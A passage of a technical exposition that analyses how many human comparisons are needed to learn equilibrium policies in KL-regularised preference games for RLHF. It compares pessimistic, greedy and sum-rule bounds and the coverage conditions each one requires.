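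X ≤ Σ π̃(b)·v(b).

Stopping here would give the linear bound X ≤ e, where e is the largest absolute value of v(b). This bound leads to 1/ε² comparisons.

The sum rule improves it. Both models give π̂ a probability of exactly 1/2 of beating itself, so the errors v(b) average to zero when b comes from π̂. One can therefore subtract Σ π̂(b)·v(b) from the right side without changing it:

X ≤ Σ [π̃(b) − π̂(b)]·v(b) ≤ D·e,

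where D is the total of |π̃(b) − π̂(b)| over all responses. An opponent can exploit the errors only to the extent that it plays differently from π̂.

The penalty limits how differently it plays. An opponent that copies π̂ leaves the value at 1/2, so X is what the opponent gains by switching from π̂ to its best response π̃. By the identity, this gain is KL(π̂‖π̃)/η, and Pinsker's inequality makes the KL divergence at least D²/2. Hence

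D² ≤ 2η·X.

Substituting into X ≤ D·e gives X ≤ e·√(2ηX), and dividing by √X and squaring gives

X ≤ 2η·e².

With many prompts, the same argument holds with e² averaged over prompts.

In the previous section's cycle with probabilities of 0.7, estimating B's chance against C as 0.73 led to a gap of almost 0.01 without regularisation. With a uniform reference policy and η = 1, the same error leads to a gap of about 0.00003, and halving the error divides the gap by four. At η = 10, the gap is about 0.0003. The general bound gives 0.0002 for η = 1 and 0.002 for η = 10, about six times the actual gap in each case.

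### From squared error to a number of comparisons

The quantity e is a maximum over all responses b. A language model can produce far too many responses for any dataset to keep this maximum small, because the fitted model could be badly wrong about a response that nobody sampled. An average error is easier to keep small.

With the KL penalty, a weighted version of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality replaces the maximum by an average. Let m be an even mixture of π̂ and π̃. The sum of [π̃(b) − π̂(b)]²/m(b) is at most 4·KL(π̂‖π̃), which equals 4ηX. This gives

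X ≤ 4η·s²,

where s² is the mean squared error of P̂ on pairs with one response from π̂ and the other from m. The price is a factor of two.

Maximum likelihood controls errors of this kind on the pairs in the data. Wu and colleagues prove that with n independent comparisons and N candidate models, the mean squared error on pairs from the same source is at most 4·log(N/δ)/n, with probability at least 1 − δ. Let C be the largest factor by which the error can grow between those pairs and the pairs that determine X. Then

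n = 16·η·C·log(N/δ)/ε

comparisons suffice. The linear bound would require n = 4·C·log(N/δ)/ε².

With a billion candidate models, δ = 0.05, η = 1 and C = 1, the squared-error bound requires about 38,000 comparisons at ε = 0.01, while the linear bound requires about 950,000. At ε = 0.001, they require about 380,000 and 95 million. At ε = 0.1, the linear bound requires only 2.5 times as many comparisons as the squared-error bound. Setting C = 1 is optimistic because it assumes the data already represent the fitted policy and its strongest opponent well. The size of C depends on where the comparisons come from.

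### Bilinear preferences

Lee and colleagues avoid the problem with the maximum by restricting the preferences. They describe each response to a prompt by a known vector φ of d features, with length at most 1, and assume

P(x, a, b) = μ(φ(x, a)ᵀ Θ φ(x, b)).

The function μ is known and increasing, and it satisfies μ(z) + μ(−z) = 1, as the logistic function does. The unknown d × d matrix Θ must be skew-symmetric, meaning that exchanging its rows and columns reverses the sign of every entry. Swapping the two responses therefore reverses the sign of the input to μ, so their probabilities of being preferred sum to 1. The learner has to estimate only Θ, whose size doesn't depend on the number of responses.

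This model can represent a cycle with only two features. Suppose A, B and C are equally spaced around a unit circle and their features are their two coordinates. A 2 × 2 skew-symmetric matrix has one free number, s, and the log-odds that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A all equal s·sin(120°). Setting s ≈ 2.54 makes each probability 0.9, as in the worked cycle. If one of the features is a constant, the model also includes Bradley-Terry with a reward linear in the features.

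Some earlier theories assign features to each pair of responses. Lee and colleagues assign them to single responses because practical RLHF systems have those available. They still assume that the features are known and sufficient, which is a strong form of realisability.

The error is now a matrix, E = Θ − Θ̂. Because every feature vector has length at most 1, the length of Eφ limits the error in the log-odds between a response with features φ and every possible opposing response at once. Averaging its square over responses from the fitted policy gives a quantity e² that data can control, and the theorem becomes

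X ≤ L·(2Lηβ + 1)·e².

L bounds the slope and curvature of μ, and β is the inverse of the penalty's curvature. The logistic function has L = 1/4 and the KL penalty has β = 1, so the factor is η/8 + 1/4, which is 1.5 at η = 10. The extra 1/4 appears because probabilities are a curved function of Θ, which adds a second-order term to the error in the first step of the proof.

Lemma 3.4, which limits the opponent's movement, has a misprint. It states X ≥ D/(2ηβ), but the appendix proves X ≥ D²/(2ηβ) and the next line of the main proof uses the squared form, so the misprint doesn't affect the theorem. The paper also assumes that the distance D is at most 1, although it can reach 2. The proof uses this assumption only for the linear bound, which can be derived without D.

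### Penalties other than KL

The proof by Lee and colleagues uses the KL penalty only to show that a policy far from the best response scores noticeably worse. This holds for any strongly convex penalty, meaning one that curves upwards at some minimum rate in every direction. Their theorem therefore covers entropy penalties, penalties towards several reference models at once, and the χ² divergence, which sums (π(a) − π₀(a))²/π₀(a) over responses. Lee and colleagues cite work showing that the χ² penalty limits overoptimisation, where training exploits the errors of a learned reward, and that Tsallis entropy can produce policies that use only a few responses.

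A policy that gives some responses zero probability violates the lower limit of e^(−η) on the ratio. Proofs that depend on the exponential formula don't apply to it, but the squared-error bound still does.

The bound depends on how strongly the penalty curves, which Lee and colleagues measure relative to the total absolute difference between two policies. On that scale, β is 1 for KL and 1/2 for χ², regardless of the number of responses. The ordinary squared distance, Σ (π(a) − π₀(a))², is also strongly convex, but its β is half the number of responses, which makes the bound useless for a language model.

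The penalty also determines how far a policy can move from the reference. Under χ², a best-response policy gives no answer more than 1 + η/2 times its reference probability. At η = 10 this limit is a factor of 6, compared with 22,000 under KL.

### Two proofs specific to KL

Wu and colleagues also prove a squared-error bound, but their argument is closer to the reward-based proofs. They compare π̂ with the best response to π̃ in the true game. Both policies are exponential reweightings of π₀, so the gap is at most η times the mean squared difference between their scores. The scores differ because P̂ differs from P and because π̂ responds to itself, while the other policy responds to π̃.

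The difference between the models contributes the squared error times e^(2η), a factor that comes from the bounded ratio. The difference between the opponents has a much larger coefficient. Wu and colleagues bound it by comparing the formulas for π̂ and π̃ term by term, and each division by a normalising constant or change of policy multiplies the bound by up to another e^η. After squaring, the coefficient is 4η²·e^(8η). At η = 1 this is about 12,000, compared with 7.4 for the difference between the models.

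They leave open whether such factors are necessary. The sum-rule argument shows that e^(8η), at least, comes from the method of proof, because combining X ≤ 4η·s² with the bounded ratio gives a smaller coefficient, 4η·e^(2η), on the squared error over pairs from π₀. At η = 1 this coefficient is about 30, compared with about 24,000 in Wu and colleagues' proof.

Zhang and colleagues also use the sum rule, but they compare π̂ with the true equilibrium π* instead of with π̃. The uniqueness proof above needs only a small change to show how this works. Let π̂ satisfy the equilibrium formula for P̂ and π* the one for P. The double sum still vanishes, and what remains is

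KL(π̂‖π*) + KL(π*‖π̂) = η·Σ [π̂(a) − π*(a)]·w(a),

where w(a) is the error in the estimated probability that a beats π*. By Pinsker's inequality, the left side is at least the square of the total difference between π̂ and π*, so that difference is at most η times the largest error in w. The equilibrium cannot jump when the estimates change slightly. Zhang and colleagues then convert the distance between policies into a gap, using the fact that the KL divergence between two exponential reweightings is at most half the squared difference in their exponents.

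Their errors involve only comparisons against π*, a fixed policy, while the proof by Lee and colleagues involves the fitted policy, which changes with the data. This difference affects which comparisons a fixed dataset must contain.

### What fails as η grows

As η increases, the penalty curves less, and the inequality D² ≤ 2ηX allows the opponent to move further. Once 2ηX reaches 4, the inequality no longer restricts D, which cannot exceed 2 anyway. The bound X ≤ 2η·e² also grows without limit as η increases, but the linear bound X ≤ e always holds, so the squared-error bound is tighter only when e is below 1/(2η).

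The two-response problem from the previous section shows the same change exactly. The judge prefers a with probability 1/2 + θ or 1/2 − θ, and a learner that can't tell which plays each response half the time. If the reference policy is also 50–50, the best response plays the better answer with probability σ(ηθ), and the learner's gap is

X = log(cosh(ηθ/2))/η.

When ηθ is small, this is about ηθ²/8. When ηθ is large, it approaches θ/2, the gap without regularisation.

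| η | Gap at θ = 0.1 | Gap at θ = 0.05 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0012 | 0.0003 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.0120 | 0.0031 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 0.0431 | 0.0181 | 2.4 |
| No penalty | 0.0500 | 0.0250 | 2.0 |

This also explains how the regularised game avoids the 1/ε² lower bound. In the argument for that bound, a bias of order ε produces a gap of ε, and the bias takes about 1/ε² comparisons to detect. With the penalty, a bias of order ε produces a gap of only about ηε². A gap of ε therefore requires a much larger bias, of order √(ε/η), which takes about η/ε comparisons to detect. The learner thus needs on the order of η/ε comparisons when ε is well below 1/η, and on the order of 1/ε² when ε is well above it. The faster rate begins to apply at gaps of around 0.1 when η = 10, but only at around 0.001 when η = 1,000, where a developer satisfied with a gap of 0.01 would see no benefit.

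A proof has to treat large η separately to recover this behaviour. Lee and colleagues use both bounds in their online analysis, so their regret guarantee returns to order √T as η grows. They point out that Wu and colleagues' bound becomes meaningless for large η because of its exponential factors.

The faster rate also applies to an easier target. Suppose a developer wants a policy that at least ties with a rival that always gives one particular answer, to which π₀ assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000. The rival's KL divergence from π₀ is log 1,000, or about 6.9, so a policy with a regularised gap of ε may lose to it by up to ε + 6.9/η. Reducing the second term to ε requires η = 6.9/ε, and substituting that into η/ε gives 6.9/ε² comparisons, which is the unregularised 1/ε² rate again. Regularisation therefore saves comparisons when the developer wants to stay near the reference policy, but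 not when they weaken the penalty to approach the unregularised equilibrium.

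## What must a fixed dataset contain, and how does pessimism use it?

With a fixed dataset of n comparisons, the simplest method is to fit a preference model P̂ by maximum likelihood and play its equilibrium. Ye and colleagues warn that training then exploits the model's mistakes. Suppose an unusual answer C is compared with a common answer A only four times and wins all four. The fitted model may put C's chance of winning close to 1, which shifts the equilibrium towards C. But even if C is only as good as A, it has a 1 in 16 chance of winning all four comparisons. Among 1,000 such answers, about 60 would do so.

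A pessimistic algorithm uses a low estimate of a policy's win rate wherever the data leave it uncertain, so the learned policy avoids answers whose good record could be luck. (Some online learners use optimism, which raises the estimate so that the learner collects the missing data.) Ye and colleagues give two pessimistic algorithms. One subtracts an uncertainty bonus from each estimated preference, and the other evaluates every policy under the worst model that still fits the data.

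### Subtracting an uncertainty bonus

After fitting P̂, the bonus algorithm computes an uncertainty for each possible comparison:

Γ(x, a, b) = max over P of |P(x, a, b) − P̂(x, a, b)| / √(λ + S(P)).

P ranges over the N candidate models, and S(P) is the sum of squared differences between P and P̂ over the n recorded comparisons. The numerator measures how much P and P̂ differ on a new comparison, and the denominator measures how much they differ on the data. Γ is large when some candidate nearly matches P̂ on the dataset but differs on the new pair, because the data then can't determine which model is right about that pair.

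The algorithm replaces P̂ with P̂ − βΓ, solves the regularised game with this payoff, and returns the first player's policy. Ye and colleagues set λ = log(N/δ) and β² = 2·log(N/δ). The true model is one of the candidates, and with high probability its S is at most log(N/δ). It then differs from P̂ by at most βΓ on any new pair, so P̂ − βΓ is never above the true value.

With three responses and a class that independently allows about ten values for each of the three preference probabilities, there are about 1,000 candidates. At δ = 0.05, λ is then 9.9 and β is 4.45. For a pair with m recorded comparisons, the bonus βΓ is at most β/√(λ + m), which is 0.04 after 10,000 comparisons and 0.42 after 100. Subtracting these amounts lowers an estimated win probability of 0.6 from 10,000 comparisons to about 0.56, and an estimate of 0.8 from 100 comparisons to about 0.38. For a pair with no comparisons,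 the limit is 1.41, so the lower estimate can fall to zero.

Counting works only for a short list of responses. With linear rewards, the bonus also covers pairs that never occur in the data. Suppose R(x, a) = θ·φ(x, a), where φ is a known feature vector and θ is unknown, and the payoff is the log-odds. Let v be the difference between the two responses' feature vectors, and let M be the sum of v·vᵀ over the recorded comparisons, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. Then Γ is at most

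√(vᵀ M⁻¹ v).

If 10,000 recorded pairs differ by one unit in the first feature and 100 differ by one unit in the second, Γ is about 0.01 for a new pair with a one-unit difference in the first feature and about 0.1 for one with the same difference in the second. *Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration* (Zhong, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) uses a bonus of the same form for multi-step zero-sum games.

In the first version of their paper, Ye and colleagues ran the calculation twice, subtracting the bonus to find the first player's policy and adding it to find the second player's. The second player wants a low payoff, so a cautious estimate for that player is high. In a preference game the two calculations are symmetric and give the same policy, so the revised version keeps only the subtraction.

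### Assuming the worst model that fits the data

The worst-case algorithm also starts from P̂, but then keeps every candidate P with S(P) ≤ log(N/δ). This set of plausible models contains the true one with high probability. The algorithm scores each policy π by

V(π) = the lowest value of J(π, π′) over all opponents π′ and all plausible models,

and returns the policy π̂ with the highest score. Ye and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

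Δ(π̂) ≤ 4β·√(C/n), with β² = 2·log(N/δ).

The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio of two errors over all opponents π′ and all candidate models P. The numerator is the squared difference between P and P̂ in the probability that the equilibrium policy π* beats π′. The denominator is the mean squared difference between P and P̂ on pairs from the data source.

In the A–B–C cycle with equal strengths and a uniform reference policy, π* is uniform. If the data contain the three pairs equally often and the three probabilities can vary independently, the coefficient C is 2/3. If only 1% of the comparisons are between options B and C and the other two pairs split the rest equally, the coefficient is 11.3, so the same guarantee takes 17 times as many comparisons.

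A gap of ε requires n = 32·C·log(N/δ)/ε² comparisons. With a billion candidates, δ = 0.05 and C = 1, this comes to about 76,000 at ε = 0.1 and 7.6 million at ε = 0.01. If both players use π̂, the duality gap is at most 8β·√(C/n). The bonus algorithm has a guarantee of the same form, but with a larger coverage coefficient.

### The proof

The argument uses pessimism first, then the choice of policy, then coverage. Pessimism ensures that V(π̂) is at most the true value of π̂ against its strongest opponent, provided the true model is in the plausible set. The gap of π̂ is therefore at most 1/2 − V(π̂).

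Next, π̂ has the highest score of all policies, so V(π̂) ≥ V(π*), and the gap is at most 1/2 − V(π*). This bound no longer involves π̂, so the rest of the proof does not depend on how accurate the fitted model is for the learned policy, which may produce answers that the dataset hardly contains.

Coverage then limits 1/2 − V(π*). Let P° and π° be the plausible model and the opponent that together produce the score V(π*). Under the true model, π* gets at least 1/2 against every opponent, including π°. So 1/2 − V(π*) is at most the value of π* against π° under the true model minus its value under P°. The penalties cancel because the policies are the same in both values, which leaves the difference in the probability that π* beats π°. Both models are close to P̂ on the data, and C limits how much more they can differ on this match-up. The resulting bound is 2√2·β·√(C/n), and the theorem rounds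 2√2 up to 4.

This proof doesn't use the regularisation strength, η, and would work equally well without a KL penalty, so it gives the 1/ε² rate of the unregularised game. Zhang and colleagues use the penalty's curvature to reach a rate of 1/ε without pessimism.

Ye and colleagues' lemma bounds the true model's S by log(N/δ), which is too small by a factor of up to two. For example, if the data are 1,000 comparisons of one pair whose true probability is 0.5, and the only other candidate is 0.6, the lemma implies that maximum likelihood picks 0.6 with probability below 0.0001. The actual probability is about 0.0007. Doubling the limit to 2·log(N/δ) fixes the lemma, and the theorem's final bound still holds because it was rounded up by enough to absorb the change.

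### Which algorithm to prefer

The worst-case algorithm has the sharper bound because it must choose one model for all prompts, whereas the bonus algorithm finds the most damaging model separately for each prompt. Suppose there are 100 equally common prompts and the class lets a model be wrong about one prompt while right about the others. A model that concentrates its error on one prompt has an error there ten times its root-mean-square error on the data. The bonus algorithm allows for that tenfold error on every prompt, although no single model makes it on all of them. Averaged over prompts, the worst-case algorithm has to allow only for the root-mean-square error. If coverage is otherwise perfect, C is 100 for the bonus algorithm and 1 for the worst-case algorithm, so the bonus algorithm's guarantee requires 100 times as many comparisons. The difference shrinks when models in the class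 that are wrong about one prompt must also be wrong about others.

The bonus algorithm is easier to approximate than the worst-case algorithm. Once the bonuses are known, P̂ − βΓ is an ordinary payoff, and the game can be solved one prompt at a time. A developer could train several preference models from different random starting points and use their disagreement as a rough substitute for Γ. The worst-case algorithm must search over models and opponents together for every policy it evaluates, and no standard training procedure does that for neural networks.

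However, the adjusted payoff breaks the sum rule. The probabilities for the two orderings of a pair of responses add up to 1 − 2βΓ instead of 1, so the two players' equilibrium policies differ, and self-play with a single policy no longer solves the game. Zhang and colleagues say that pessimistic methods need careful tuning in practice. Ye and colleagues' experiments test neither algorithm, because their offline baselines, DPO and IPO, train directly on the comparisons without a pessimistic correction.

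### Why covering the equilibrium is not enough

In ordinary offline reinforcement learning, a dataset needs to cover only the optimal policy. A pessimistic learner gives low estimates to poorly covered alternatives and loses nothing by ignoring them. In a game, the learner can avoid poorly covered actions itself but cannot stop an opponent from using them.

*When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) shows the consequence with two small games. The first player chooses a row and wants a high payoff, and the second chooses a column and wants a low one.

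| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| a₂ | 0 in game 1, 1 in game 2 | 0.75 |

The equilibrium of game 1 is (a₁, b₁), and that of game 2 is (a₂, b₂). The dataset contains (a₁, b₁), (a₂, b₂) and (a₁, b₂) equally often, but never (a₂, b₁). The data therefore look the same in both games, even though they include each game's equilibrium.

Suppose the learner plays a₁ with probability p and b₁ with probability q. In game 1, the first player could switch to a₁ and the second to b₁, so the duality gap is at least 0.5 − 0.25(p + q). In game 2, the first player could switch to a₂ and the second to b₂, so the gap is at least 0.25(p + q). These two lower bounds add up to 0.5 for every p and q, so the gap is at least 0.25 in at least one of the games, however much data the learner has.

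A preference game with only two responses shows the same thing. Suppose there is no KL penalty, and A always beats B in one world while B always beats A in the other. The equilibrium pair is A against A in the first world and B against B in the second. A dataset of these two pairs covers the equilibrium in both worlds, but it only compares each response with itself, which gives no information. As in the earlier argument with two biased coins, no mixture of A and B has a small gap in both worlds. Here, the learner's gap is at least 0.25 in one of them.

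Cui and Du's condition, unilateral concentration, requires the dataset to cover every pair of policies in which one player uses its equilibrium policy and the other uses any policy. They prove that a pessimistic algorithm can learn the equilibrium from such a dataset, and that leaving out even one of these pairs can make the equilibrium impossible to learn. The condition is much weaker than covering every pair of policies. If one response out of 1,000 beats all the others, the dataset needs only the 999 pairs of responses that include it, out of 499,500.

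Zhong and colleagues reach the same conclusion for games with a linear structure. Their condition, low relative uncertainty, applies the feature-based bonus to one-sided deviations from the equilibrium. A dataset can satisfy it without containing a particular deviation, as long as other comparisons vary in the same features. They prove upper and lower bounds in terms of this uncertainty that match up to factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

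These impossibility results use equilibria that give some responses zero probability. The KL penalty excludes such equilibria, because π* gives every response at least e^(−η) times its reference probability. Zhang and colleagues cite Cui and Du for the claim that one-sided coverage is necessary. However, Cui and Du's counterexample does not apply unchanged to the regularised game, because a dataset sampled from that game's equilibrium eventually includes every pair that the reference policy can produce.

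The dataset may have to be large, though. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.9 and the reference policy is 50–50. If both responses in each recorded pair come from π*, the share of pairs that compare A with B is 48% at η = 1, 3.5% at η = 10 and 0.07% at η = 20, and the rest compare a response with itself. With regularisation, coverage is scarce rather than missing, so a larger dataset can make up for it, but the size needed rises steeply with η.

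### How much the refined condition relaxes this

The coefficient C in Ye and colleagues' theorem takes the worst case over all opponents, so one poorly covered opponent makes the bound useless even if it poses no threat. A refined theorem for the worst-case algorithm replaces that maximum with a minimum. For any opponent π′, the gap is at most the sum of

- a coverage term, 4β·√(C(π′)/n), where C(π′) is the coverage coefficient for π* against π′ alone, and
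- a suboptimality term, which is the lowest value of J(π*, π′) under any plausible model, minus V(π*).

The bound uses the best choice of π′. Ye and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, since an opponent that the dataset covers well can replace the worst one if it is nearly as damaging.

In a symmetric game, choosing π′ = π* gives the best trade-off. Under every model, π* has value exactly 1/2 against itself, so the coverage term is zero and the suboptimality term is 1/2 − V(π*). No other choice does better, because the two terms always sum to at least 1/2 − V(π*). The refined theorem therefore bounds the gap by 1/2 − V(π*), which the first two steps of the proof had already established.

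The comparisons only have to rule out models in which some opponent beats the equilibrium policy π* by a clear margin, after penalties, so not every win rate has to be precise. Suppose ε = 0.01 and, ignoring penalties, π* beats an inferior rival with probability 0.9. An error of up to 0.41 in that win rate is harmless, while the error for an evenly matched rival can be at most 0.01. Since the error shrinks like 1/√n with n comparisons, the match-up with the inferior rival needs only about 1/1,700 as many.

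The relaxation doesn't help against a rival that the dataset never compares with π*. In the two-response example, B always beats A under some plausible model, so V(A) is 0 and the bound is 1/2, the largest gap possible. Cui and Du's counterexample is just as hard as before.

The first step of the proof shows that the gap of the learned policy is at most 1/2 − V(π̂). A developer could in principle check the policy by computing this bound from the data and the model class, without knowing π* or C. This requires solving the difficult search over models and opponents for one policy, and the bound is valid only if the class contains the true model.

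### What strong preferences cost

In the first version of Ye and colleagues' paper, with log-odds between −B and B as the payoff, β² contains an extra factor of 1/γ². Here γ is the smallest slope of √σ(z) for z between −B and B. If the strongest preference has probability p = σ(B), the factor is

1/γ² = 4/(p·(1 − p)²).

| Strongest preference p | B | 1/γ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 85 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 444 |
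| 0.95 | 2.94 | 1,684 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 40,404 |

The required number of comparisons grows in proportion to β², and allowing preferences of up to 0.99 instead of 0.95 multiplies this factor by 24. Much of the increase comes from the method of proof. With n comparisons of a single pair, the variance of the estimated log-odds is about 1/(n·p(1 − p)), which is 4/n at p = 0.5 and 21/n at p = 0.95. The number of comparisons needed to estimate the log-odds to a given accuracy therefore rises about fivefold over that range, while 1/γ² rises about 53-fold, from 32 to 1,684.

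The revised version has the same title and abstract as Ye and colleagues' NeurIPS 2024 paper. Its payoff is a probability, so γ no longer appears. Strong preferences are slightly easier to estimate than weak ones, because the variance of an estimated probability is p(1 − p)/n, which is largest at p = 0.5.

Γ again needs an extra factor if a linear Bradley-Terry reward generates the probabilities and the uncertainty is expressed in terms of features. Ye and colleagues multiply the feature-based formula for Γ by 1 + e^B, where B limits the size of each reward. This factor is too small, because two rewards between −B and B can differ by 2B, and at that difference the inverse slope of σ is e^(2B) + 2 + e^(−2B). At B = 1, the factor should be 9.5 instead of 3.7.

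### Coverage for language models

Ye and colleagues doubt that real datasets have adequate coverage. They cite an earlier RLHF experiment in which the trained policy gave its answers, on average, more than e²⁵ (about 70 billion) times the probability that the starting model gave them. They also measured a KL divergence of 456 between two released chat models, Gemma-7B-it and Gemma-2B-it, on 15,000 prompts, treating the larger model as the source of training data for the smaller one. They conclude that the coverage coefficient "probably explodes in realistic scenarios" and turn to online learning.

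The figures are weaker evidence than they look, because C measures how far candidate models can disagree about π* while agreeing on the data, not ratios of probabilities. Those ratios multiply over tokens, so a factor of 1.13 per token becomes e²⁵ after 200 tokens. C can be moderate even when no recorded response resembles those of π*, for example if preferences depend on ten known features and the recorded pairs vary in all of them. But this requires the model class to be right about responses far from the data, which is not guaranteed for a preference model based on a neural network.

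When the dataset's pairs are sampled from π₀, the bound of e^η on probability ratios also bounds the coefficient C. The proof uses C only for the opponent π°, which is a best response to π* under some plausible model, so the relevant C is at most e^(2η), or about 485 million at η = 10. A policy in this game can reach a ratio of e²⁵ only if η is at least 25, and the bound e^(2η) is then too large to be useful.

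Developers can also improve coverage by comparing more pairs of the responses they already have. Ye and colleagues did this by including several of the possible pairs when a prompt in their training data had more than two responses. Four responses to one prompt give six pairs, and splitting them into two separate pairs leaves four of those uncompared. But developers cannot learn from these extra pairs how π* fares against a kind of answer that none of the behaviour policies produces.

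## Can a fixed dataset suffice without pessimism?

Pessimism keeps the learner from favouring answers that look good in the data only by chance. Wu and colleagues prove that the KL penalty can be enough without it. Their offline algorithm, which they call greedy sampling, fits a preference model by maximum likelihood and returns that model's equilibrium policy, with no uncertainty bonus and no search over plausible models. It needs on the order of 1/ε comparisons, whereas Ye and colleagues' guarantees for pessimistic algorithms require 1/ε². However, Wu and colleagues' bound also grows exponentially with η, so it is useful only when the penalty is strong.

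### Why lucky answers do limited damage

Suppose all answers are equally good, and the reference policy π₀ produces each of 1,000 answers with probability 1 in 100,000. If each of these answers appears in four comparisons, about 60 of them win all four by luck. The fitted model assigns those 60 a win probability of 1 against any other answer and 1/2 against each other.

Without a penalty, the equilibrium of this model puts all its probability on the 60 lucky answers. Under π₀, their combined probability is 0.06%. The equilibrium with the penalty multiplies the odds of producing one of them by e^(η/2), because the model puts their win rate 1/2 above that of the other answers. Since π₀ is the true equilibrium here, the gap is the learned policy's KL divergence from π₀, divided by η.

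| η | Share of lucky answers | Best-response gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 8% | 0.03 |
| 20 | 93% | 0.33 |

The estimates are worst for answers that π₀ rarely produces. With a strong penalty, the learned policy rarely produces them either, so the errors hardly matter. At η = 20, the penalty is too weak to ensure this, and the errors can affect the result.

### The theorem

Wu and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the learned policy has a gap of at most ε if the number of comparisons m satisfies

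m ≥ 8η·(e^(2η) + 4η²·e^(8η))·C·log(N/δ)/ε.

N is the number of candidate preference models, which must include the true one. C is a coverage coefficient that equals 1 when both responses in every pair come from π₀.

The proof doesn't require the fitted model to underestimate anything. It starts from their squared-error bound, in which the gap is at most 2η·(e^(2η) + 4η²·e^(8η)) times the fitted model's mean squared error on pairs from π₀. That error is at most C times the error on the dataset's own distribution, which maximum likelihood keeps below 4·log(N/δ)/m. Multiplying these factors gives the condition.

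The maximum-likelihood step uses the same lemma as Ye and colleagues' proof, with a constant that is too small by a factor of up to two. Correcting the constant raises the 8 in the condition to 12.

For Bradley-Terry preferences with rewards between 0 and 1, Wu and colleagues give a milder condition, m ≥ 6η·e^(2η+1)·C·log(N/δ)/ε, where N now counts reward functions and the gap is measured in penalised reward lost. The factor e^(8η) disappears because a response's reward doesn't depend on an opponent. The constant in this condition is also too small, by a factor of nearly four, because the proof divides by the slope of σ instead of its square.

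### What the theorem requires in numbers

The table shows how many comparisons suffice for a gap of 0.01 when N = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and both responses in each pair come from π₀. The second column uses the condition as published. The third uses the sum-rule argument, which gives 16η·e^(2η)·log(N/δ)/ε comparisons. The last is for Ye and colleagues' worst-case pessimistic algorithm, whose coverage coefficient is at most e^(2η) on such data.

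| η | Greedy, Wu and colleagues | Greedy, sum-rule argument | Pessimistic, Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 1,900 | 3.9 million |
| 0.5 | 230,000 | 22,000 | 8.6 million |
| 1 | 95 million | 120,000 | 23 million |
| 2 | 2.3 trillion | 1.7 million | 170 million |

These are upper bounds, so a developer may need fewer comparisons. At η = 0.1, a gap of 0.01 needs no data at all. The gap of π₀ is about η/2 times the variance of the responses' win rates against π₀. This variance can't exceed 1/8, so π₀ has a gap below 0.007 whatever the preferences are. A gap of 0.001 would be a meaningful target at this η, and the theorem guarantees it with about 10,000 comparisons.

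At η = 1, nearly all of the 95 million comes from the term with e^(8η). The sum-rule argument avoids this term, which reduces the requirement by a factor of about 800 for the same algorithm and data. Increasing η from 1 to 2 multiplies the published requirement by 24,000, while increasing the number of candidate models from 1,000 to a billion multiplies it by only 2.4.

At η = 1, the published greedy bound is lower than the pessimistic bound only for gaps below about 0.0025, even though it has the faster rate. These theorems alone therefore don't show that greedy sampling needs less data to reach a gap of 0.01, although the sum-rule argument does support that conclusion. Wu and colleagues simulated only online learning, so they report no measurements to compare with the offline bounds.

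### Which policy the data must cover

Wu and colleagues say that their result requires only "single-policy coverage". In offline reinforcement learning, this phrase normally means that the dataset covers the optimal policy, and they use it in that sense when they describe earlier work. In their own theorem, the single policy is π₀. The coefficient C is the largest value, over all prompts and pairs of responses, of

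π₀(a)·π₀(b)/(μ₁(a)·μ₂(b)),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the distributions that produced the first and second responses.

Because the ratio is bounded, a dataset that covers π₀ also covers every policy that matters in the proof, up to a factor of e^(2η). These policies include the unknown equilibrium and the strongest opponent of the learned policy. In this respect the condition is closer to all-policy coverage, except that the penalty provides most of that coverage without further assumptions about the data.

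The claim of single-policy coverage is defensible because the ratio is at least e^(−η). If a dataset covers pairs from the equilibrium policy π* with coefficient C*, then C is at most e^(2η)·C*, so the theorem still applies but may require up to 7.4 times as much data at η = 1.

A developer who collects new labels can set C to 1 by sampling both responses from π₀. With an existing dataset, C can be enormous. Suppose a different model wrote the responses and gave some 200-token answer 5% less probability per token than π₀ does. That answer is then about 28,500 times more likely under π₀, and a pair of such answers is about 810 million times more likely. C is infinite if the developer sampled from π₀ but excluded unlikely tokens, as is common. The developer can avoid this by also using the restricted sampler as the reference policy.

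Wu and colleagues define μ₁ and μ₂ as the empirical distributions of the responses in the dataset. Taken literally, this makes C infinite whenever π₀ can produce an answer that the dataset lacks, as a language model always can. The proof holds if μ₁ and μ₂ are instead the distributions from which the responses were drawn, and C = 1 refers to those distributions.

### Some exponential growth is unavoidable

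A small example shows that, with data from π₀, the required number of comparisons grows exponentially with η, though more slowly than in the theorem.

Suppose π₀ gives a rare answer r with probability e^(−η/2) and a common answer A otherwise, and r either always beats A or always loses to it. The equilibrium policy produces r about half the time in the first case and with probability about e^(−η) in the second. Only a comparison between r and A shows which case holds, and getting one takes about e^(η/2)/2 pairs from π₀ on average.

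At η = 20, that is about 11,000 pairs. Until such a pair appears, any policy the learner chooses has a gap of at least 0.027 in one of the two worlds. Pessimism can't help, because the missing information is about an answer the learner may need to use.

In the worst case, the number of comparisons must therefore grow at least as fast as e^(η/2). The sum-rule argument shows that growth at the rate e^(2η), up to a factor of η, is sufficient.

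### Covering the equilibrium instead

Zhang and colleagues reach the 1/ε rate under a different coverage condition. Their algorithm fits the payoff by least squares, computes the exact equilibrium of the fitted game and returns both players' policies. It works for any two-player zero-sum game with a KL penalty, including games where the players have different roles. When the data are preferences, the payoff is the preference probability and each recorded label is a noisy observation of it.

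They bound the duality gap by a constant times

(η + η³)·C_uni·log(N/δ)/n.

The factor η + η³ comes from their stability argument, in which only errors in comparisons against π* matter. The argument also works in asymmetric games. The sum rule for preferences doesn't apply there, but the other errors still cancel because one player loses whatever the other gains from them.

With the proof's constants, N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, about 530,000·C_uni comparisons are enough to bring one player's gap to 0.01 at η = 1. At η = 10, the number rises to 440 million·C_uni, while the condition published by Wu and colleagues requires more than 10⁴² comparisons with C = 1.

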